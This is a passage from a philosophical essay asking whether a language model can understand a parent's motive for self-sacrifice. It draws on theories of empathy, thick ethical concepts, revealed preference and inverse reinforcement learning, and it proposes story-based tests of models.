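If Paul is right, the childless friend doesn't know what it is like to love a child of one's own. She might also fail to imagine how much the child's life mattered to the father, since parenthood has never changed her own values.

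Paul was mainly asking how anyone can rationally decide to become a parent without knowing what it will be like. Whether an outsider can understand why a parent acts is a different question. Someone who has never tasted durian can understand that her neighbor drives across the city to buy one because he loves the taste and the shops nearby don't sell it. She can also work out that he would stay home if she brought him one. But she can't tell whether she would find the taste worth the drive. She understands his motive less well than another durian lover does, but better than someone who has only a list of his trips.

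Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist who later turned to philosophy, thought that our ability to understand another person's experience depends on how remote it is from our own. Everyone has felt sadness and anger, so we usually understand them in others easily. We can understand extreme or unusual versions of familiar experiences with more effort, by extrapolating from what we have felt ourselves. Jaspers believed that other experiences connect to nothing in the observer's life. He thought that we cannot understand these however hard we try, and that the people who have them share no language with us for describing them.

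The friend seems able to understand a parent's love for a child by building on feelings she already has. She may have waited in a hospital during her sister's surgery, and she can imagine a much stronger fear for a small child who depends on her for everything. She might get some of it wrong, but she can correct her picture by talking to parents, and nothing suggests that she would be as lost as Jaspers was with his most puzzling cases.

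A being that has never felt anything would have no feelings to extend, so this reply helps the friend but not the machine. A language model, if it feels nothing, is even further away than Jaspers's hardest cases, since it would have no access even to sadness and anger. It would still have the words for human experiences, unlike the people Jaspers described, who had experiences that no common words fit.

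### Crockett on what AI cannot know

In *What AI Can't Know*, an essay on Buddhist ethics, Crockett argues that nobody can program compassion into a machine. In Crockett's view, ethical wisdom belongs to people with bodies, who develop it through their relationships with one another. Crockett writes that "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot," as Crockett did with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had surgery for a failing heart.

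Crockett was distracted that day and worried for weeks about having wasted what might have been their last time together. The essay acknowledges that a Buddhist AI has its attractions. It could quote any scripture at any hour, and it would have no fears or bodily desires to lead it astray. It could accurately repeat the Buddhist teaching that nothing lasts, but the teaching presumably means more when it comes from a teacher who may not survive the week to a student who is afraid of losing her.

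Crockett had already described a more direct comparison in the Mind & Life Podcast. Crockett asked the Dalai Lama in person about the role of outrage in movements for social justice, and later put the same question to a chatbot that imitates him. The chatbot answered that anger is not enough and that we need compassion for both those who suffer and those who cause the suffering. Crockett found this entirely reasonable and rewatched the video of the real conversation, expecting something much wiser, but the words fell far short of Crockett's memory. Crockett said that in the room the answer had "reverberated through my whole body", bringing an understanding, still hard to put into words, of how outrage and compassion fit together.

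Crockett concludes that words alone can't transmit a teaching. People pass on understanding partly through their physical presence, and a chatbot has no mortal, vulnerable body. Even if it were put in a robot, it would not have a human body.

The chatbot's answer was about as good as the transcript, so the story is good evidence that we can learn little about what lies behind an answer from how sensible it is. The story is weaker evidence that Crockett learned something in that room that words could not convey, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri have warned that AI can give scientists illusions of understanding, and a meeting with the Dalai Lama could do the same.

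Jason D'Cruz, responding to Crockett's Guardian article, objected that written empathy is not inherently inferior. He asked whether the love letters of Heloise and Abelard, the medieval French couple, are any less human for being written. He accepted that meeting face to face has advantages. But if letters can carry real empathy, the trouble with a chatbot would have to be that nobody on the other end feels anything, not that it only sends text.

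The psychologist Mark Thornton takes a similar view, saying in Dartmouth's *Quoted* (2026) that people get "a synthesis of human empathy" from AI. A model that writes a kind letter to the father's family draws on the words of many people who have grieved or comforted others. On Dilthey's view, a human reader could relive something of their experience through those words, but it doesn't follow that a program trained on the same words relives anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against confusing how people receive a system's output with the bodily, emotional and social conditions that would justify attributing a humanlike mind to it.

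Crockett's point about mortality seems especially relevant to self-sacrifice, because the father risked his life, and a chatbot has no life to lose. But the point is about teaching, and applying it to understanding requires a further argument. An immortal being could still know that a man who dies in a fire loses every later day with his family, and that he would have wanted those days. It might never fear death, but many people have never seriously feared for their lives either, and we don't usually say they can't understand a rescuer.

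All of this assumes that language models feel nothing, which nobody has shown. Poole (2026), in *An AI cannot ‘know’ in every sense*, discusses the finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal "emotion-related representations" that affect its behavior. She notes that the researchers do not claim to know whether the model feels anything. If it did, the argument from empathy could not rule out in advance that it understands self-sacrifice, though its feelings might be nothing like a parent's.

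### How much would be missing

If the argument is sound and language models feel nothing, they might lack the firsthand understanding that Bailey describes but have other kinds. Or they might not understand the parent at all.

Bailey's position supports only the more modest conclusion, because she presents humane understanding as a distinct kind of understanding, alongside the kinds we get from narratives and from taking a perspective without emotion. The stronger conclusion requires showing that an observer without feelings can't say what the parent is acting for or what would change the act. The kidnapper example makes that claim look doubtful, at least for simple cases.

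But some cases are harder. A father might know that his child can't be saved and go in anyway, so that the child doesn't die alone. An observer who thought his only goal was the child's survival would expect him to stay outside. Many parents would think of this other motive as soon as they pictured the scene. Someone who had never loved or feared for anybody might not think of it until another person mentioned it. They could then add it to a list of things that parents want, but they might have little idea what else belongs there.

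Feeling may therefore be a very good way, perhaps the best, to find out what matters to someone. This makes the stronger conclusion partly testable, because an observer without feelings should make mistakes in new cases that a loving person would avoid. If a language model kept getting such cases right, including ones unlike anything in its training text, it would be hard to argue that it did not comprehend what the parent was acting for. It could still lack humane understanding. A woman who asks a chatbot why her brother went back into a burning house may want someone to see the fire as he did, and a correct answer would not give her that.

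## Whether understanding a motive requires seeing it as good

Some philosophers hold that we understand why someone wants a thing only when we can see what is good about it. On this view, an observer can understand why the father went into the fire without feeling anything about it, but she must think that a child's life is worth a great risk.

In a famous example from *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. We would probably keep asking, perhaps whether the mud is a symbol of something or whether he enjoys the feel of it. Until he gives an answer like this, we don't understand him, even if we can predict that he will reach for the mud and be upset when we take it away. A doctor might trace the desire to a head injury, but we still wouldn't see the point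 of having the mud.

No human would ask the father why he wanted his child to live, but a visitor from a species that never raises its young might. The answer "because it's my child" might explain as little to the visitor as "because it's mud" explains to us about why someone wants mud.

### Grimm's alien

Stephen Grimm (2017), in *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue*, imagines a traveler from a remote corner of the universe who studies a human being and works out how his beliefs, desires, loves and fears depend on one another. The traveler can then explain why the man did one thing and not another. Grimm thinks the man might still complain that the traveler doesn't "really" understand him.

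The traveler doesn't know what human experiences feel like, but Grimm thinks it's even more important that the traveler can't take up the man's attitudes, that is, imagine what it would be like to care about things as he does. This is close to simulation, except that Grimm emphasizes caring rather than how experiences feel.

*On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* (Morales-Carbonell, 2021) summarizes two kinds of understanding that Grimm distinguished in an earlier paper. One is a grasp of structure, like a good mechanic's grasp of an engine. The other is "understanding-as-taking-to-be-good", recognizing what another person wants as desirable or worth choosing. Grimm argues that the second kind requires a different attitude, which nobody can reach just by grasping more structure.

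Still, the traveler seems able to say what would have made the father act differently, which is part of understanding his act. For example, it can say that he would have stayed outside if he had seen his child on the lawn. If it can answer every such question as well as the childless friend can, it is hard to say what it has failed to understand, other than that it doesn't itself care about the child.

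### Motives we understand and reject

We also seem to understand people whose aims we think are terrible. Grimm discusses a television series in which the classicist Mary Beard walks through the ruins of Ephesus, where Romans went to buy slaves. Beard guesses that the buyers thought they were doing their shopping. They might have wanted a gardener or a tutor for their child, and worried about being cheated. She says we have to get into their mindset to "understand rather than just deplore" what they did.

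This fits Grimm's view better than it seems to. A tutor for one's child is a good thing to want, so we can see what attracted the buyer and still condemn the purchase. Grimm says we should look for the "aspects of the good" under which people act, even when their actions disgust us. He is asking us to find something good in what the person wanted, not to approve of the act.

The kidnapper passes this test easily, since everyone can see what is good about money. Spite is a harder case. Suppose a man burns down his rival's house and gains nothing except perhaps the satisfaction of revenge. If that satisfaction counts as something good, the man with the mud could say that having the mud satisfies him, and the test would rule out almost nothing. If it doesn't count, most of us understand the arsonist without seeing anything good in what he wanted.

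In *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, Lilian O'Brien argues instead that to understand an action as a rational response to a situation, we must judge that it was justified or at least permissible. She imagines three people who are puzzled by Al Gore's decision to concede the 2000 US presidential election, and who all hear the same explanation, that fighting on for too long could cause political unrest. The first is persuaded that Gore was right. The second still thinks he should have held out longer, but sees that his reasons were weighty and that conceding was permissible. O'Brien thinks that both understand the concession, and that Grimm's word "desirable" may be too strong for the one who still disagrees. The third keeps asking why avoiding unrest matters more than keeping a Republican out of the White House. She may end up with a theory about Gore's psychology, but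 in O'Brien's view she doesn't understand his action.

The parent who thinks the father should have stayed with the two younger children on the lawn might consider his choice indefensible, not just mistaken. On O'Brien's account, she then wouldn't understand his action as a rational response, even though she would have felt the same urge to go in and could say exactly what he hoped to achieve. O'Brien allows that she may still understand him psychologically, and that seems to be enough for comprehension. O'Brien also suggests that someone who wrongly believes an action was justified misunderstands it. If so, we can't know whether we understand the father until we have settled whether he was right to go in, which is a question about ethics more than about him.

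### Appreciation without endorsement

Thomas Schramme (2024) argues in *Empathy as a means to understand people* that to understand someone at a minimal level, we only need to appreciate their perspective as "valid", meaning that we can make sense of it even if we don't agree with it. His example is English slave owners in the late 18th century. If it seems impossible to understand how they could treat human beings as property, Schramme thinks that is only because we assume understanding has to end in some kind of approval. It isn't hard to appreciate their particular reasons for what they did. Deeper understanding, of the kind we might want from a friend, could require more agreement.

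Schramme also applies this to the saucer of mud, saying that we don't have to imagine wanting the mud ourselves, but this is less convincing. We know what people do with money, so we can appreciate why a slave owner wanted to get rich, but there is nothing to appreciate about wanting the mud until we hear more. Schramme accepts that we may need to see people's purposes to make sense of what they do, which is most of what Anscombe's example shows. An observer has to see the child's life as something a person could have reason to want, but the observer doesn't have to want it.

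Morales-Carbonell raises a different objection to Grimm, about how we judge that something is desirable. He takes Grimm to mean that I can judge a thing desirable only if I recognize that I could desire it. But we find out what we can desire in much the same way as we find out what other people can desire. To learn whether Sven could want chocolate, we can check whether he has eaten it before, ask whether his sister likes it, or imagine him with a box of it. I can use the same methods on myself. If that is right, Grimm's second kind of understanding is often just more grasp of structure. Morales-Carbonell allows that we might make ourselves actually desire what another person desires, and so understand them in a way that no grasp of structure provides, but this would cover fewer cases than Grimm had in mind.

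The childless friend could use these methods to work out that she can want a child's survival as badly as the father did. The alien traveler could work out that fathers can want it that badly. If the traveler can't desire anything, it can never truthfully say the same of itself. But that is a fact about the traveler, and it isn't obvious why this would stop it from understanding the father.

### "Selfless" as a thick concept

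Another argument for the importance of values begins with the words we use for acts like the father's. "Self-sacrifice", as defined so far, is mostly descriptive, so an insurer could check whether an act met the definition. "Selfless" also praises the person. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate "thick", a label Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with "thin" concepts such as "good" and "wrong", which give very little information about what a thing is like. We can call many kinds of acts bad, but we call an act selfish only if the person puts herself ahead of others in some way.

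If the praise is part of the concept, then someone who doesn't see what there is to praise might not be able to use the concept properly. John McDowell made an argument to this effect in 1981, known as the disentangling argument. Applied to "selfless", it runs as follows:

1. Suppose we could split "selfless" into a neutral description, which fits all selfless acts and no others, and a separate element of praise. Then someone could learn which acts are selfless from the description alone, without understanding why anyone admires them.
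2. Nobody could do this. An outsider who did not understand the admiration would be unable to tell which new acts people would call selfless.
3. So we can't split "selfless" in this way.

A common explanation for the second step is that thick concepts are "shapeless". This means that, without relying on our values, we could not pick out any feature that selfless acts share and other acts lack.

Croom defends McDowell with an example about courage in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*. Suppose someone describes courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man trying to read in a hospital room full of crying babies might show great determination by slapping every one of them, but nobody would call him courageous. Adding that the determination must be "appropriate" doesn't help, because we need values to decide what is appropriate.

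A critic could reply that this was a poor description of courage to begin with. So take a more careful description of selflessness, on which a selfless person knowingly accepts a serious risk for another person's sake and wants nothing for herself. Three people in three different towns run into burning houses and come out with burned hands, each carrying something under a coat:

- A woman has gone in for her neighbor's baby.
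- Another woman has gone in for her husband's golf clubs. He has told her for years that her life matters less than his comfort, and she has come to believe it.
- A man has gone in for a list that belongs to the leader of his group. It names the families whom the group plans to drive out of town.

These acts look the same to someone watching from the street, and the description fits all three. But most people would call only the woman with the baby selfless. They would probably call the woman with the golf clubs servile and the man with the list a fanatic.

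An outsider could try to fix the description by adding that the person must be trying to save a life. This excludes the golf clubs and the list, but it also excludes a son who gives up his career to look after a father who is lonely but not dying. The outsider could replace "save a life" with "meet a serious need", but a fanatic believes his leader's needs are serious. Requiring the person to act for something worth the sacrifice, without treating their own life as worthless, seems to work, but the outsider can apply this condition only if they know what is worth sacrificing for.

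The example is not conclusive. Some people might call the man with the list selfless "in a horrible way", which suggests that the word has a neutral core meaning and that the praise comes from how we normally use it. The fact that we can't state a neutral description is only weak evidence that there isn't one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it took an empirical discovery to establish that water is H2O. People could pick out water long before that. Selfless acts might also have something in common that nobody has discovered.

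### Following a concept without holding its values

McDowell's second step requires an outsider to *understand* the admiration but not to share it. Williams, who accepted McDowell's argument, thought that an anthropologist could learn to follow a community's use of a word like "chaste" without holding the community's values. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he thought she must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of the concept. She has to see things as the community does while she works out what its members would say, but afterward she never has to call anyone chaste herself.

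A. W. Moore, another British philosopher, describes this as the difference between a disengaged and an engaged grasp of a concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can tell when the concept applies and understand people who use it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also willing to use it herself, because she shares the concerns that give it its point. An atheist may have a disengaged grasp of "blasphemous" and know which jokes a religious friend would call blasphemous.

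So even if McDowell is right, a cynic who thinks self-sacrifice is foolish could still pick out the selfless act among the three rescues. He may be especially good at it, since he has to recognize selfless people in order to mock them.

McDowell's main opponents were non-cognitivists, who believe that moral statements mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs about facts. Many of them reply that we can split thick concepts. Allan Gibbard invented a tribe, the Kumi, who call an act "gopa" if it is the killing of an outsider in the face of danger. They first notice that an act fits this description and then glory in it. We could easily learn to apply "gopa" without glorying in anything. But Gibbard gave the word a neutral description when he invented it, so his example shows only that a concept could work this way. R. M. Hare admitted that we rarely have neutral equivalents for our own thick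 words, but thought we could create them, for instance by saying "rude" in a tone that cancels the criticism.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka split thick concepts but still agree with McDowell that the outsider would fail. On their analysis, a courageous act is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. An observer can't apply this analysis without knowing which things are good and how good they are. A similar analysis of "selfless" would explain the three rescues, because golf clubs aren't worth a burned hand and driving families out of town isn't good. If this is right, an observer needs a general sense of what is valuable to recognize selfless acts, but no special sensitivity to selflessness.

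### A model trained on how people use the word

A language model might have learned only the neutral similarities among acts that people call selfless, such as the danger and the lack of reward. If McDowell's argument, which wasn't about machines, is right, such a model should do well on familiar stories and badly on new ones in which those similarities are misleading. To test this, researchers could write groups of stories like the three rescues, in which the risk, the injuries and the lack of self-interest are the same and only one act is selfless. The stories would also have to differ clearly from anything in the training text. A failure would fit McDowell's argument, but the model might just be bad at reading stories.

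Success would be more interesting. It could mean that selfless acts do share a neutral pattern too complicated for people to put into words, and that the model has found it, which would count against McDowell. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) similarly suggests that if we can disentangle the meanings of moral terms, a machine could in principle compute answers to problems that contain thick concepts.

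The other explanation is that the model has, in some sense, come to value selfless acts. Anyone who accepts McDowell's argument would have to say this about a model that kept succeeding, because he thinks nobody can master the concept without understanding why people admire them.

A language model is not much like McDowell's outsider, because its training text includes stories of sacrifice, sermons, and arguments about whether somebody's mother was admirable or let herself be exploited. A model could learn from these what people think is worth a sacrifice and use that to judge a new case. It would then be in roughly the position of Williams's anthropologist. Success on new stories would be good evidence that the model understands the motive in this disengaged way, but it might have no concern of its own for anyone.

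The two explanations predict the same answers about our own word "selfless", so it would help to test the model with different values. Researchers could describe an invented community that admires people who risk their lives for family records, because its members believe that the dead live on in those records. The community also considers it shameful to risk one's life for a newborn who has no name yet. Researchers could then ask the model which rescues this community would praise. A neutral pattern learned from our use of "selfless" would give the wrong answers. A model that could follow unfamiliar values might get them right, as a good anthropologist would.

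Most existing tests of moral judgment are broader than this. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality, and found that the language models of the time had a promising but incomplete ability to predict people's judgments. Those models are long out of date, and a good overall score would not show whether a model could tell the three rescues apart.

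Asking models to describe their own values is even less informative. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports on such self-descriptions, including a task in which models arranged 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions. It warns that the models' ease with moral vocabulary may reflect the kinds of moral argument common in their training text. A model could define "selfless" correctly and still misapply it to someone like the woman with the golf clubs.

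### Understanding through love

An older and more demanding view holds that we fully understand only what we love. Jordan Wales, a theologian at Hillsdale College, takes this view from Augustine and applies it to AI in an interview reported in We Over Me's *What AI reveals about intelligence, love and humanity*. For Augustine, understanding a thing means appreciating it for what it is, not for what we can do with it. Wales gives the example of a child who learns to borrow and carry in arithmetic without seeing what the symbols stand for. He says mathematics became meaningful to him when he learned calculus and the equations began to point to something real and almost musical. The article concludes that since a machine can't love, it can only reflect what the people who build and use it love.

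Wales's example shows that a person can follow rules without understanding them. It is weaker evidence that understanding requires love, because a student can understand what calculus is about and still dislike it. The article also doesn't argue for its claim that nobody could program love into a machine.

Love does make people attentive. A father who loves his daughter may know which stuffed animal she would go back for, and so which room to search first. But in that case love, like feeling, may just be a good way of finding things out. An Augustinian could answer that knowing such things about the child is not yet understanding her. By that standard, the kidnapper doesn't understand the parents, however well he predicts them, because he sees their child only as something they will pay for. But by the same standard, a police negotiator who has never met the family and calmly works out what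 they fear most might not understand them either.

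## What behaviour alone reveals about a motive

An observer who could never speak to parents or read about them would have to rely on what they do. At best, she would have a complete record of their actions, like the insurer's table but with an entry for every situation. Simple arithmetic shows how much such a record can reveal about why a parent runs into a fire.

Suppose a parent counts their own life as 1 and the child's life as w. Going in raises the child's chance of survival by d and carries a risk r that the parent will die. The expected benefit is w × d and the expected cost is r × 1, so the parent goes in if

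wd > r

This looks like Hamilton's rule, but w stands for how much the child matters to the parent, whatever genes they share.

If d is 0.5 and r is 0.2, a parent who goes in shows only that w is greater than 0.4. The child's life might matter to them a thousand times as much as their own, or less than half as much. Watching the same parent in other fires would narrow the range. If they would also go in when r is 0.45 but not when it is 0.6, with d unchanged, then w is between 0.9 and 1.2.

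### One act, three explanations

So far, the parent cares about the child's life and judges the risk correctly. But imagine three fathers outside identical burning houses, with d at 0.5 and r at 0.2:

- Adam cares about his child, with w at 0.5. The benefit of going in is 0.25, which is more than 0.2.
- Victor doesn't care about his child at all, so w is 0. But if the child died, he would feel guilt that counts for 0.5 on the same scale. Going in halves the chance of that, which is again worth 0.25. (This ignores the fact that he can't feel guilty if he is dead.) Any guilt worth more than 0.4 would send him in.
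- Owen cares a little, with w at 0.1, and thinks the risk is only 0.04. He sees a benefit of 0.05, so he goes in too.

We could never tell Adam and Victor apart by watching them in more fires of this kind, because d multiplies the child's value and the guilt in the same way. If a father had both motives, we could learn only their sum from his choices. To separate the motives, we need a case where each father knows that if he stays outside, he will forget the fire and never feel guilty about it. Victor would then have no reason to go in, but Adam would have the same reason as before. To pick out Owen, we could tell the fathers the true risk.

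| | This fire | If he knew he would forget it | If he knew the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (cares about the child) | Goes in | Goes in | Goes in |
| Victor (fears guilt) | Goes in | Stays out | Goes in |
| Owen (misjudges the risk) | Goes in | Goes in | Stays out |

Nobody can run the test with the forgotten fire, but Batson ran a mild version of it in experiments that let people walk away from a stranger's suffering.

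Beliefs matter even more in a case like the one in Maryland. If the child was already out of the house, the true value of d was zero, so the product of w and d was also zero, however large w was, and could not exceed the risk. An observer who used the true figures would have to conclude that love could not explain the act.

### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study preferences by looking at people's choices instead of speculating about what goes on in their minds. In the theory economists built on this idea, someone who takes tea when she could have had coffee for the same price reveals a preference for tea. The theory also requires some consistency, so she shouldn't take coffee the next time she has the same options. If her choices are consistent enough, economists can describe her as maximizing a single quantity, which they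 call utility.

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish behaviourists, who think that preferences only redescribe what people do, from mentalists, who think that preferences are as real as electrons, and side with the mentalists. For a strict behaviourist, Adam's and Victor's preferences are nothing more than their choices, so the two men differ only in that they would choose differently in a case that will never arise.

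The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the theory in *Rational Fools* (1977), objecting to what he called "definitional egoism". If whatever a person chooses counts as serving his interests, a father who dies for his child has served his own interests, and nothing he could have done would show otherwise. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists give a person a single ranking of options and expect it to describe his choices, welfare, interests and view of what he ought to do. He thinks someone who saw no difference between these would be "a bit of a fool".

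Sen proposed two further concepts, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy means that another person's welfare affects our own, as when hearing about torture makes us sick. Sen considered acts based on sympathy egoistic "in an important sense", because they can help a person pursue her own pleasure and avoid pain. Commitment means that a person chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative would, or at least that she chooses it for reasons other than her own welfare.

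Sen's use of these words can be confusing, since a father who loves his child would normally say that he acted from sympathy. *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) clears up some of the confusion by separating the feeling from the motive. Adam would be devastated if his child died, so he has sympathy in Sen's sense. But his act is *based* on sympathy only if he goes in for his own welfare and would otherwise stay outside. Sen's test is whether the person would have made the same choice without expecting it to be best for her own welfare. The forgotten fire is one way to apply this test to Adam and Victor.

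But several motives remain possible even after Sen's test. Peacock points out that a person might set her own welfare aside and help someone in order to obey God. Sen would call this commitment, but by Batson's definition it isn't altruistic, because the other person's good is not the ultimate goal. A father who went in only because he believed God commanded it would go in even if he knew he would forget the fire. He would no longer go in if a priest he trusted told him that God had released him from the duty, and this would distinguish him from Adam. Each new case separates only the motives that somebody has thought to compare.

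The word "reveal" is also a problem for anyone who wants to explain behavior without referring to mental states. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports Sen's argument that behavior can reveal a preference only if there is an inner state to reveal. If there is one, a person's behavior may express it or hide it. A man who doesn't care about his child, but whose neighbors would despise him if they knew, might act just like Adam for years.

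### Inferring goals with an algorithm

Computer scientists have developed a method for working back from choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each act in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to get high scores. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm starts with the acts and estimates the reward function behind them. From a record of what a father did in many fires, it could estimate w.

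To do this, it needs an assumption about how people act on what they want. The simplest is that they always choose the best option. A more common one is that they are noisily rational, meaning the probability of an act is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. In the fire above, with β at 20, a father whose w is 0.5 goes in about 73% of the time, and one whose w is 0.3 goes in about 27% of the time. Seeing a father go in then makes it more likely that w is above 0.4, but no longer proves it.

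This allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. Suppose Owen always thinks the risk is a fifth of what it really is. He goes in whenever 0.1 × d > r/5, which is the same as 0.5 × d > r, so he does exactly what Adam does in every fire. An algorithm that assumed he knew the risks would converge on w = 0.5 as it got more data, when his w is really 0.1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that if the assumed model of decision-making is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

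Such a mistake can also lead to wrong predictions. Adam and Owen act differently once a firefighter tells them the true risk, so an observer who had confused the two would be wrong about what Owen does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what behavior reveals about an agent's beliefs about the world. Several sets of beliefs may fit the same behavior, so the paper examines which actions remain possible in new circumstances without assuming that the agent holds any particular set.

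### Why simple explanations are not enough

It might seem that we only need more observations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the observer has all of them. She already knows what a person would do in every situation, so she can predict him perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching. This complete record is his policy, π. They then divide the person into a reward function R, which represents what he wants, and a planner p, which turns what he wants into acts and contains all his biases and mistakes:

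p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and has to work out the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given the right planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

That planner sounds like a cheat, and scientists usually deal with such explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. But some very strange explanations of Adam turn out to be about as simple as any:

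- He wants nothing, and his planner is just the record of what he does.
- He plans perfectly, and all he wants at any moment is to do the thing he does.
- He wants to avoid everything he does, and always picks the option he likes least.

Each of these takes only a few lines of code in addition to the record. No explanation can be much shorter than the record, because it has to reproduce the record. An observer who preferred the shortest explanation might therefore choose the insurer's table, which contains no motive.

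An even stranger explanation reverses both halves of the ordinary one, which is that Adam wants his child to live and acts fairly sensibly. In the reversed version, Adam wants his child to die but is so bad at getting what he wants that he reliably does the opposite. This explanation fits everything he would ever do, and it takes only slightly more code than the ordinary one. A robot that accepted it would try to help Adam by blocking the stairs.

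Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the strange ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for things. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the reasonable explanation is more complex as a conjecture. Their results about the strange explanations are firmer, although they depend on using a reasonable programming language.

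Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example is more realistic. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may think from Bob's manner that he has the winning cards, and want to seduce him by letting him win a lot of money. These motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Normally we could find out which one she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we would already be assuming a lot about how people behave.

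### How people manage

No sane observer thinks that Adam is trying to kill his child and failing. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule this out just by observing behaviour and preferring simple explanations. We also need what they call "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people tend to want and what mistakes people tend to make. They infer that people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's motives.

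Simulation could be one source of such assumptions. When the childless friend imagines herself in the father's place, she uses her own mind as the planner and does not consider that he might be reliably doing the opposite of what he wants. But the mathematics does not require the assumptions to come from simulation.

Psychologists have described how people use such assumptions with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs in light of evidence:

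P(goal | act) ∝ P(act | goal) × P(goal)

After a person acts, the probability that they have a particular goal is proportional to how likely the goal seemed beforehand, multiplied by how likely the act would be if they had that goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) reapplies this rule after each new act.

Suppose a neighbor sees a man run into a burning house and thinks he is equally likely to be after a child or a box of cash. Through a window, she sees him reach the landing, where the child's room is on the left and the cash is on the right. She assumes that people in smoke head toward what they want 90% of the time. He turns left, so she is now 90% sure that he is after the child. At a second fork he again heads toward the child, and she becomes about 99% sure.

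If she had assumed that people usually head away from what they want, the same two turns would have made her 99% sure that he was after the cash. The turns also don't help her decide between Adam's motive and Victor's, because both men would turn left equally often. If she thought beforehand that love was 20 times as likely as guilt, she should still think so.

According to *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), models of this kind describe human judgments well, including judgments about emotions and about people who make mistakes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a model in which the person plans only a little way ahead and replans as they go. It can recognize a goal even when the person backtracks or fails, much as we would still know what the man wanted if he had opened the wrong bedroom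 door first. This is good evidence about how people infer immediate goals, such as reaching a room, but weaker evidence about how they judge what the goal is ultimately for.

Experiments can replace some assumptions with evidence. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behavior alone doesn't show what a person wants, and proposes collecting behavior on tasks where researchers already know the reward. Researchers could, for instance, pay participants to carry dolls out of a simulated fire and measure how badly the participants misjudge the danger. If participants typically thought the risk was a fifth of its true size, the researchers could correct their estimate for Owen. They would still have to assume that people misjudge real fires in the same way, and that the participants wanted the money.

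### Asking the person

The obvious way to learn why a father went in is to ask him. He can tell us what he believed about the risk and whether he thought the child was upstairs, which his actions may not show. He can also answer questions about cases nobody could arrange, such as the forgotten fire.

Considering what people say doesn't formally escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because speech is also behaviour. A complete record of Adam's behaviour would include everything he would say, and under the explanation that he wants his child to die, "I love her" would count as one more failure to get what he wants. To learn about people's motives from what they say, we have to assume that they usually try to say what they believe and that they know something about their own motives.

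The first assumption seems safe in most conversations, but the second needs more care. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when researchers change the order of the questions. People also overlook their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can't simply adopt a person's own account of how rational he is, since he might have answered differently if we had asked another way.

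Even a sincere answer can be ambiguous. "I couldn't have lived with myself" sounds like Victor's motive, but Adam might say it too. Because Adam cares about his child, he expects to feel terrible if the child dies, and he may mention the feeling only to show how much he cares. It might help to ask the man who says this whether he would have stayed outside if he could have forgotten it all, but his answer would be a guess about himself.

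Some statements about a motive are more credible than others. If a father shouts "She's still upstairs" before he runs in, he can't be making up a reason afterward, and he has no time to think about how it sounds. If he later admits something that makes him look worse, such as having thought there was only a little smoke, that is more credible than a claim that makes him look heroic. A statement is also more credible if it fits what he did, for instance if he says he went in for her and he ran straight past the cash.

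### What a model can get from text

A language model's training text includes a great deal of testimony, which a program that only watched parents through a window would lack. The text may also contain the assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. When a newspaper reports that a man "didn't realize how fast the fire was spreading", it attributes his act to a mistake rather than a wish to die. Millions of such sentences show which mistakes people think are common and which motives they consider too strange to mention. A model that had learned these patterns could reject, for much the same reason we do, the theory that Adam wants his child to die.

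Writing is behavior too, so the theorem applies to it, but it applies equally to everything people have ever seen or heard each other do. If it showed that a language model can't understand the father's motive, it would also show that his neighbors can't. The theorem does show that perfect prediction of acts or sentences doesn't prove that a model has worked out what anybody wants.

A program can make some use of written descriptions. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a system that converts a written account into a formal planning problem, then infers a person's goal with Bayes' rule. But its designers built in the assumption that people are noisily rational. A language model would have to learn its assumptions from the text itself.

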